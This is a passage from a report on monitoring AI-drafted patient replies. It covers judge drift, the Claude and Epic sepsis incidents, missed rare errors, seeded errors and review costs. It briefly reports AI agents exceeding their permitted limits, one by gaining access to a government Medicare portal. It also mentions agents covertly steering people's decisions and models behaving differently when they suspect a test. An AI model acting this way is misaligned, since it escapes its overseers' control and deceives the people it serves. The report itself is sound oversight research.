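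Their paper argues for this approach and lists open problems, but it does not test the whole procedure on a deployed system. It covers only models that predict something, such as a diagnosis, and leaves out language models. The paper cites a 2024 review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some makers may have had plans they didn't publish.

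Testing only the overall average can also hide a decline in one group. In some of Li's simulations, quality fell on only one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the stronger of two AI judges scored 30% of the outputs. Separate tests for each topic could detect it from the same number of scores.

### A changed system or a changed judge

If an AI judge suddenly marks 5% of drafts as wrong instead of 3%, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks to tell which. In the first, the judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. Since those drafts never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In the second, clinicians label fresh drafts, because the fixed cases can't show how well the judge handles current ones.

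| Judge's scores on fixed cases | Clinicians' error rate on fresh drafts | Likely explanation for the extra flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | The assistant, the inputs or the correct answers changed |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge changed |
| Changed | Higher | Both the judge and something else changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The judge is misreading something new in the drafts, such as a different style |

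The clinicians' rate has its own sampling error, so an unchanged rate may only mean the sample was too small to show a rise. Clinicians may also have become stricter, which the service can check by having them re-label old cases. When medical guidelines change, the clinicians also have to update the labels on the fixed cases.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also suggest using a CUSUM or a sequential test to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. Statisticians have applied sequential tests in hindsight to death rates among heart surgery patients in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them.

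Li tested an automated version of the fixed-case check on a real change of judge, from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items, re-scored one at a time after every fifth output, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 outputs. With only 50 items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

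A stricter judge can also make a healthy system appear to be failing. When Li told the judge to mark more harshly, the best settings correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other. But the system had also become worse in half of those runs. The method attributes the problem to the judge whenever the alarms for the judge and the system are close together, so it would not report the system's decline until someone had dealt with the change in the judge. The method comes from a single-author preprint and was tested on simulated streams, and its settings may not suit other judges.

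An average score can miss the most serious problem with a new judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model was stricter on a small reference set that included deliberately chosen clean and flawed proposals, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a wider pool. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations might not have noticed the problem.

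If a judge has become uniformly more lenient, the service can adjust the judge's scores. If the judge now ranks drafts in a different order, the service has to re-score the old drafts before comparing them with new ones. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the service should not use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls can distinguish these cases. They developed the test on three pairs of models and then tried it on only two more. The result can also depend on the task, so a service should run the test on its own drafts. On code reviews, for example, the new Mistral model was more lenient than the old one but could still tell good work from bad.

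### Faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

Three faults degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, and they were hard to find because they overlapped. Anthropic introduced a routing fault on 5 August and the other two with changes on 25 and 26 August. One of the later faults made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious errors in code. The other sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word.

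Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late that month. On 29 August, a routine change sent many more requests to the wrong servers and complaints rose sharply, but staff did not immediately connect the two. They fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and reversed the last of the other changes on 12 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

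Anthropic blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, among other things. The routing fault would also have been hard to detect at first because it affected only a small share of requests. If a fault put an ordinary error into 0.8% of the patient service's drafts, the service would need about 6,000 labels a month to detect the rise. At 16%, the share of requests affected in the worst hour, it would need only about 50.

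The overall share also understated the effect on some people. Once the wrong server had handled a user's request, it would probably handle the follow-up messages too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which an exact rule can easily find.

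The Claude Code problems of 2026 followed a similar course. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. A bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and an instruction to be brief was in place from 16 to 20 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a wider set later showed a 3% drop.

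Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The service through which other companies use Claude was unaffected, so testing that service alone would have missed the problem. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the tool's instructions more broadly, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. Tests of the patient service should likewise cover the complete assistant, with its instructions and patient records, as well as the underlying model.

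### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also perform worse in a new hospital than it did in its developer's tests, starting on the first day. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

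In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. They measured the *area under the curve*, the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. The model scored 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard settings and 12% of its alerts were correct.

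Part of the gap probably comes from how people defined sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor and may not have suited other hospitals. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on them may give the doctor little new information.

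These studies do not show that the model became worse over time. If it performed poorly at Michigan from the start, a control chart based on its first months there would have used that performance as its baseline and raised no alarm. Dolin and colleagues therefore distinguish a test for decline from a test against a fixed minimum. A hospital needs both, and it should set the minimum before it sees its own results.

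Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version did better than the original at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, and the risk score needed to do so ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more cases than it expected. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

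## Measuring what the monitoring misses

Most of the earlier calculations for dangerous errors assumed that a clinician who reads a dangerous draft will recognise the danger. But reviewers miss some errors in the drafts they read, and they seem to miss more when errors are rare and the draft looks competent. The patient service therefore has to measure how much its software and reviewers miss, and how long they take to deal with what they find.

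### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss more targets when they are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

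The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. In the patient service, dangerous errors appear in 0.02% of drafts, and each kind of error is rarer still.

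Professionals miss rare targets too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period showed a cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers that had been added. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that the 14 radiologists had missed in the clinic, so the signs were visible.

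The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers, so that share may not fully explain the result. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what seemed to be real patients. The planted cases included some cancers that an earlier reader had missed, so 30% may be higher than the radiologists' usual miss rate.

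People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and dismiss doubtful cases more readily, and they may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. If this is right, shorter review sessions might help, although the experiment did not test them.

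These experiments used images, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to reading text. But only about 1 in 126 of the drafts flagged for the clinicians in the example is dangerous, which is close to the 1-in-100 condition in the laboratory. If the clinicians missed 30% of the 16 dangerous drafts among those flagged, they would find about 11. The check and the clinicians together would catch 56% of the month's 20 dangerous drafts instead of 80%.

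### Trusting a competent-looking draft

A reviewer may also accept a wrong draft because the software is usually right, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulation of almost the same task as in the patient service. About 20 primary-care physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some containing planted errors.

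A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that for each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it adequately, and that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

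If physicians missed about 67% of the erroneous drafts and sent about 40% unchanged, they must have edited roughly a quarter of them and still left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a clinician has checked a draft properly. Unchanged drafts may be less common in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But clinicians can improve a reply's tone and still overlook bad advice.

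The simulation was small. If 14 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 46% to 88%. In practice, doctors might notice more errors when they know the patient and fewer at the end of a long clinic. The results also don't show how many of the missed errors were due to trust in the software, because the physicians might have overlooked the same errors in a colleague's draft.

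Human review can work much better than this. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were common, and a misheard word is often easier to spot than plausible bad advice.

People may also defer to an AI system on matters of judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which AI agents helped people make research decisions while covertly favouring one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence would require comparing this figure with how often people choose the same option without an agent.

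*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that over-reliance grows through routine use. Each satisfactory answer makes people a little more trusting, and severe failures are too rare to correct the habit. The paper is a perspective rather than an experiment, but its argument fits the patient service, where a clinician who read 100 random drafts every working day would come across a dangerous one about once every ten weeks.

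### What has helped reviewers

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts, several of which are described below.

| Change to the search task | Result |
|---|---|
| A delay before people can answer | The effect remained |
| Live feedback on which areas they had not looked at | No more thorough search and no smaller effect |
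| Half of the items shown at a time | The effect remained |
| Video recording of the searchers | Better detection overall, but the effect remained |
| Two people searching | Mixed results |
| Choosing the item most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people picked a suspect in every image |
| Choosing that item, then deciding whether it is a target | The effect returned at the second step |

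Rewards may help people detect rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected these targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, although rarity still affected their searches more than reward did.

Practice on known targets has also worked. In an earlier set of seven experiments, the only successful change was to insert bursts of common targets and tell people afterwards whether they had been right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered the known targets throughout the task. Participants found more of the real targets (76% in one experiment, up from 68%) without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

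The benefit did not extend to targets left out of the practice cases. Participants who searched for both a T and an O but practised on only one letter became no better at finding the other. The participants were students searching for simple shapes, so clinicians may respond differently. Still, if the patient service's practice cases all concern chest pain, clinicians may look harder for errors about chest pain but not about medication.

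Inserting known cases is not necessarily better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people who review AI outputs take extra steps before high-impact actions and write a justification in their own words. They cite evidence that explanations from the AI system do not reliably correct over-reliance on it. A clinician who has to write down why a patient can safely wait may notice that the draft gives no reason, but the service would have to test whether this works.

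### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a flaw that staff place in the review stream to test whether anyone catches it. Because staff know how many errors they placed, they can calculate the catch rate without searching the unflagged drafts.

Airports do something similar. Becker and colleagues describe how many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must take *proficiency tests*, in which they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

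The patient service could seed 50 dangerous drafts and follow them through each stage.

| Stage | Seeded drafts that reached it | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Clinicians who read the flagged drafts | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Whole process | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The 95% interval for the overall catch rate of 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. With 200 seeded drafts and the same catch rate, it would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The table also shows that each stage loses ten seeded drafts, so improving only the software would leave half of the losses.

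The service can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors it has missed. If clinicians confirmed 12 real dangerous drafts that month, dividing by 0.6 gives a total of 20, so eight probably went out. Using the ends of the interval gives totals of about 17 and 26, before allowing for chance variation in the 12. The estimate is imprecise but affordable, since reading the 40 flagged seeds costs $160, plus the time to write all 50. Finding missed errors by random sampling would mean reading more than half of the unflagged drafts.

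### Keeping seeds realistic, hidden and harmless

The estimate is right only if the seeded drafts are about as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose a process catches 90% of dangerous drafts that state a wrong fact but only 25% of those that leave out a warning, and real errors are split evenly between the two kinds. Its true catch rate is 57.5%. If all the seeded drafts contained wrong facts, because these are easier to write, the service would measure about 90%.

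The seeds, like the test set for an AI judge, should include past incidents that the monitoring missed, such as those revealed by a complaint or a hospital admission. New kinds of error may still be harder to catch than any of the seeds.

Reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate real detection for this reason, and that AI models also behave differently when they suspect a test. Evans and colleagues gave their seeded cases fictitious names, identification numbers and suitable histories, and added them slowly. No radiologist reported recognising one. The patient service could do the same, and add its seeded drafts before the automated check so that they arrive in the clinicians' queue like any other draft. Clinicians should know that seeding happens, as the radiologists did, but not when or in which drafts.

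Too many seeds would also change the task. Normally, about 0.8% of flagged drafts are dangerous. Adding 40 flagged seeds in one month would raise the share to 2.7%, which might make clinicians more alert. Greater alertness would be welcome, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeding continued. Spreading the 50 seeds over five months would raise the share to only about 1.2%.

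Above all, a seeded draft must never reach a patient. Evans and colleagues blocked their planted cases from official reports, and revealed that a case was planted only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. In the patient service, the sending software should refuse any seeded draft, even if a clinician approves it, and staff should account for every seed daily. A clinician who catches a seed needs to know at once that it was a test, or she may waste time trying to call a patient who doesn't exist. Staff should also exclude seeds from the monthly error count, because including 50 dangerous seeds would raise a true count of 20 to 70.

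### Capture–recapture

Another method, which statisticians call *capture–recapture*, requires no artificial errors. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have a mark. If half of them do, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

The patient service could apply it to two methods of finding dangerous drafts. The first could be the check and the clinicians who read its flags, and the second a search of hospital records for patients who became seriously ill after a reply. Suppose the first method finds 12 dangerous drafts, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first method found six of the second method's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If its 12 are 60% of the total, the total is 20. The general formula is

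estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both

or 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the methods found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different drafts, so they missed an estimated four. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anything from the 16 already found to about 25.

The formula assumes that each method is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other finds it. In practice, some errors are easier for both methods to find. Suppose there are 20 dangerous drafts, half of them obvious and half subtle. The first method catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, and the second catches 80% and 20%. On average they still find 12 and 10, but about eight appear on both lists because both methods find mostly obvious errors. The estimated total is about 15 instead of 20.

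Errors that neither method can detect make the estimate too low. If another 20 dangerous drafts left out a warning and neither method could detect the omission, the lists would still contain 12 and 10 drafts, with six in common. The formula would still give a total of 20 and four missed drafts, when the true figures were 40 and 24, and nothing in the lists would reveal the mistake.

For this reason, two AI judges are a poor pair, since language models often make the same errors. Both methods also need to search all the drafts. If clinicians read only what the check had flagged, every error they found would already be on the check's list. For example, if the check flagged 16 dangerous drafts and the clinicians confirmed 12 of them, the formula would give 16 × 12 / 12 = 16, as if the check had missed nothing.

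The estimate can also be too high. If one method mainly finds wrong facts and the other mainly finds omissions, few errors will appear on both lists. An overlap of three instead of six would double the estimate to 40. False alarms on one list also raise the estimate, so clinicians should confirm every case first. They also need a clear rule for what counts as dangerous, because experts often disagree.

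Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If two very different methods find few of the same errors, at least one of them is probably missing a lot. A large overlap is weaker evidence, because it could mean that both methods work well or that both find only the easy cases.

### How long detection takes

An organisation can detect an error and still act too late to prevent harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the event to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the remedy.

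They illustrate this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent exceeded its permitted limits during a training run. The company's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began, and an instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that staff are expected either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. This run continued for five times as long.

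In another case, most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the problem. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. At least 32 days passed in between, about 3,000 times as long as the 15 minutes in the September case. Responding faster to flags would not have shortened that period.

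An average detection time leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. At the end of July, OpenAI could not have included the Medicare case in any average, so the average would have made detection look faster than it was. An organisation should therefore report detection times together with a catch rate. Seeded errors provide both, because staff know when they placed each one.

For urgent errors, the most useful measure is the share that someone stops in time. Suppose the patient service runs its check after replies go out. Its clinicians catch 12 of the month's 20 dangerous replies, but they reach three of the affected patients only the next morning, too late to help. The catch rate is 60%, but the service acted in time in only 45% of cases.

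Delays can also grow suddenly. The check for dangerous errors normally flags about 67 drafts a day, which take a clinician a little over two hours to read at two minutes each. If a faulty update increased the flags tenfold, one clinician working eight hours could read only 240 of the 670 daily flags, and about 3,000 would be waiting after a week. The service should decide in advance who will help, which flags they will read first, and at what point it will switch the assistant off.

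Pistillo and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI companies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing about 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's do, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. They acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. That may be fast enough to study a pattern of behaviour, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

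### Testing the people behind AI monitors

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work. The researchers report that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step or of the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The companies may have run tests they haven't published, but outsiders can't assume that the reviewers catch most of what reaches them.

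Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report three measures of human review to the government or in their public safety reports:

- The share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.
- The total time from an agent's action to the remedy, divided into the three parts described above.
- The share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject when an AI agent asks them to approve an important decision, such as releasing a model.

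They also want companies to report separately any flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise, a company could shorten its average response time by removing people from the process.

These measures are sensible, but they are only proposals, and no company has yet shown how well they work. Apollo already runs tests of this kind, so it may benefit if more companies need them. Companies could improve a single percentage just by choosing easy seeds, so an independent evaluator should choose the seeds, or at least check them, and publish separate results for different kinds of flaw.

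The first measure covers the whole process, so it may reveal little about the human reviewers. If a company seeded 50 flaws among its agents' work and the automated stages discarded 40, only ten would reach a person. If reviewers caught eight of those, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 49% to 94%. So the company would also need to place some seeds directly in the reviewers' queue. At Anthropic's volume of about 50 transcripts a week, adding five seeds a week would mean that about one transcript in eleven was a test, and placing 50 seeds would take ten weeks. Real flaws may be much rarer than one in eleven, so reviewers might still do worse in ordinary weeks than in the test.

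## Choosing methods by error cost and context

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. The patient service can use this comparison to decide whether clinicians should read every draft, some or none. The comparison depends on a few numbers that the service knows only roughly, and on harms that it may not want to put a price on.

### When checking every output pays

Suppose a share p of outputs contain a serious error, reviewers catch a share r of those errors before they take effect, and each miss costs L. Checking one output then averts p × r × L of harm on average. If a check costs c, checking every output before use pays when

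p × r × L > c

One in 5,000 of the patient service's drafts contains a dangerous error, and a missed one costs $50,000 on average. A perfect reviewer would therefore prevent an average of $10 of harm per draft. Since each review costs $4, reviewing every draft saves money only if clinicians catch more than 40% of the dangerous errors.

Clinicians may well do worse than that. In the simulation described earlier, physicians who answered patients' messages using AI drafts missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. If the service's clinicians caught only a third, each $4 check would avert $3.33 of harm.

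Having clinicians read every draft to catch ordinary errors almost never pays. These errors occur in 2% of drafts, so even if clinicians caught 80% of them, each error would have to cost more than $250 to justify the checks. An error such as a wrong clinic address usually costs far less.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers have long used a similar rule for parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) attributes this *all-or-none rule* to *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. The break-even share of faulty parts is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a faulty one through. Above that share, the factory should inspect every part.

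The patient service's ratio is $4 to $50,000, or 1 in 12,500. Dangerous errors are more common than that, so by Deming's rule clinicians should read every draft. But this break-even rate is correct only if inspectors find every fault. If clinicians catch half of the dangerous drafts, the rate rises to 1 in 6,250. If they catch a third, it rises to about 1 in 4,200, and reading every draft costs more than it saves.

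The rule excludes sampling because, if faults occur at random, every part is equally likely to be faulty, so inspection is worth its cost either for every part or for none. Inspecting a tenth of the parts costs a tenth as much and catches a tenth of the faults, so inspecting all of them or none of them is always at least as good. Baudin (2017) reports that Deming called acceptance sampling a waste of money and said it guaranteed that some customers would receive defective products.

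Sampling is still useful for measuring errors, even though this is a good argument against using it to catch them. To apply Deming's rule, the factory must know the share of faulty parts. If that share is above the tipping point in some batches and below it in others, a sample can show which batches need full inspection. Course notes from the University of Rhode Island recommend no inspection for a stable supplier with proven quality, full inspection for critical parts and sampling in most other cases.

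### Flagged drafts and the rest

After an automated check has run, the drafts it flagged are more likely to be dangerous than the rest, so the service should apply the rule to each group separately. The check from the earlier example catches 80% of dangerous drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Suppose clinicians catch half of the dangerous drafts they read.

| | Flagged drafts | All other drafts | Total |
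|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts to read | 2,016 | 97,984 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous drafts among them | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Dangerous drafts clinicians catch | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost, including $1,000 for the software | about $9,000 | about $392,000 | about $401,000 |
| Harm averted | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Reading every draft costs $401,000 and averts $500,000 of harm, but $400,000 of that benefit comes from the flagged drafts, which cost only $9,000 to read. Reading the unflagged drafts costs the other $392,000 and averts $100,000 of harm. That is about $196,000 for each dangerous draft caught, so reading them is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than that.

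The true cost per catch is probably higher, because the drafts that the software missed may also be hard for people to judge, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If clinicians caught 30% of the dangerous drafts in the unflagged group, each catch would cost about $327,000.

The service can also have clinicians read some of the unflagged drafts. If they catch half of the dangerous drafts they read, any group with more than one dangerous draft in 6,250 is worth reading. For example, reading the 5,000 unflagged drafts with the highest risk scores would cost $20,000, which would be worthwhile if they included one of the four missed dangerous drafts.

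### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others as before. Each figure is the monthly harm averted minus the monthly cost of checking.

| Assumption | Reading flagged drafts | Reading the rest as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +$391,000 | −$292,000 |
| A miss costs $5,000, not $50,000 | +$31,000 | −$382,000 |
| A miss costs $500,000 | +$3,991,000 | +$608,000 |
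| Dangerous errors occur in 1 in 1,000 drafts, not 1 in 5,000 | +$1,991,000 | +$108,000 |
| Clinicians catch 80% of dangerous drafts they read, not 50% | +$631,000 | −$232,000 |
| Software catches 20% of dangerous drafts, not 80% | +$91,000 | +$8,000 |
| Software wrongly flags 10% of harmless drafts, not 2% | +$359,000 | −$260,000 |
| A clinician's check costs $1, not $4 | +$397,000 | +$2,000 |

Reading the flagged drafts is worth the cost in every row of the table, so the service can start before it has good estimates. Whether to read the rest depends mainly on the cost of a miss, the base rate and the software's catch rate, which the service probably knows less well than the price of a check. The service could plant known errors in drafts to learn whether the software's catch rate is closer to 80% or 20%.

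Better reviewers alone would not make reading the unflagged drafts worthwhile. Even if clinicians caught all four dangerous ones, the review would cost $392,000 and avert $200,000 of harm.

### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule leaves out false alarms and delay. Suppose clinicians wrongly stop 1% of sound drafts, and each false alarm costs $20 because a colleague has to read the draft and write a new reply. False alarms then add $0.20 to the cost of each check. If waiting for the check costs patients an average of $1 per draft, the full cost is $5.20, and reading every draft pays only if the catch rate is above 52%.

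The rule also assumes that the base rate is known. Suppose the service thinks the rate of dangerous errors is probably 1 in 20,000, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, even a perfect reviewer would avert only $2.50 of harm per draft. But the weighted average of the two rates is about 1 in 6,900, at which a perfect reviewer would avert $7.25 per draft. Most of the reason to check therefore comes from the higher rate, even though it is unlikely. Reading 10,000 random drafts for $40,000 would help show which rate is right, because clinicians who catch half of the dangerous errors would find about five at the higher rate and probably none at the lower one.

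The rule also leaves out the benefit of finding an error's cause. If each dangerous draft found in the unflagged drafts led to a fix that prevented three more, reading the unflagged drafts would avert $400,000 of harm, just enough to cover the cost of reading them.

Finally, some people will object to putting a price, such as $50,000, on a stroke. The service can avoid this by reporting the cost per dangerous draft caught, which is about $9,000 / 8, or $1,100, for the flagged drafts and $196,000 for the rest. The medical director still has to choose between patients, but can do so by asking whether $392,000 a month would protect more of them if the service spent it on something else, such as nurses to answer the telephone.

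Protection can also differ between groups of patients in ways an average doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 of the drafts are for patients who write in languages other than English, and the software catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, as the judge did in the earlier validation example. Reading the unflagged drafts in this group would cost about $49,000 per dangerous draft caught, roughly the cost of a miss. Even if it cost somewhat more, the service would have good reason to read them, because these patients would otherwise be much less protected than everyone else.

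### Five contexts

When errors are frequent, minor and reversible, a random sample is usually enough, alongside exact rules for errors that a program can define. These methods are inadequate if an error that staff classed as minor causes serious harm, or if the sample is too small to show whether the error rate is above the limit.

When errors are rare but severe, software screens every output before use, and experts read the outputs it flags. The organisation also plants known errors to measure what share the whole process catches. A low catch rate is evidence that the process is inadequate, and so is a serious error that the organisation learned about only from a patient or a hospital.

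When cases need specialist judgement, experts should assess them against written criteria, and a second reader should independently assess at least a sample. This can remove most of the saving from using AI. Ahuja argues that an AI tool is worth using even under full review if checking its output takes much less work than doing the task, as when it extracts fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. If experts still disagree about the criteria, the organisation may have to leave the decision to a person.

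**Irreversible actions by agents.** Review comes too late if an agent has already sent a payment or deleted a record. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching an agent's freedom to the risk. The agent could take low-risk actions alone, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and get independent verification for high-risk ones. They also recommend that separate software, not the model, decide whether each action may go ahead. In the patient service, an agent could look up appointments freely and ask a nurse before cancelling one, while the booking system blocks it from changing a prescription. These controls are inadequate if the software allows a test action it should have blocked, or if people approve requests too quickly to have read them.

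Some harms are visible only in aggregate or much later. Suppose the assistant advises 30% of English-speaking patients with a cough to wait two weeks before seeing a doctor, but 33% of other patients with similar symptoms. Each draft may be defensible, and a clinician reading them one at a time would probably never notice the difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 drafts from each group. Staff looking for such patterns need records of what later happened to patients and, ideally, a comparison group whose messages clinicians answered without the assistant. Tracking outcomes is inadequate if many patients' outcomes are missing or become known only after the harm is permanent.

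| Context | Main method | What must accompany it | Evidence that it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, minor, reversible errors | Random sample | Exact rules where they fit, and a way to correct errors | A "minor" error causes serious harm, or the margin of error includes the limit |
| Rare, severe errors | Automated check before use, with experts reading the flags | Seeded errors and a random sample of unflagged outputs | Low catch rate overall or for one group, or serious errors found only by outsiders |
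| Specialist judgement | Experts with written criteria | Second readers and a way to settle disagreements | Experts still disagree, or later outcomes contradict them |
| Irreversible actions by agents | Limits on permissions and a check before each risky action | Independent verification and a tested way to stop the agent | A forbidden test action goes through, or approvals take only seconds |
| Harm visible only in aggregate or later | Comparison of groups and outcomes over time | Follow-up records and a comparison group without AI | Missing outcomes, or harm that is permanent before the data arrive |

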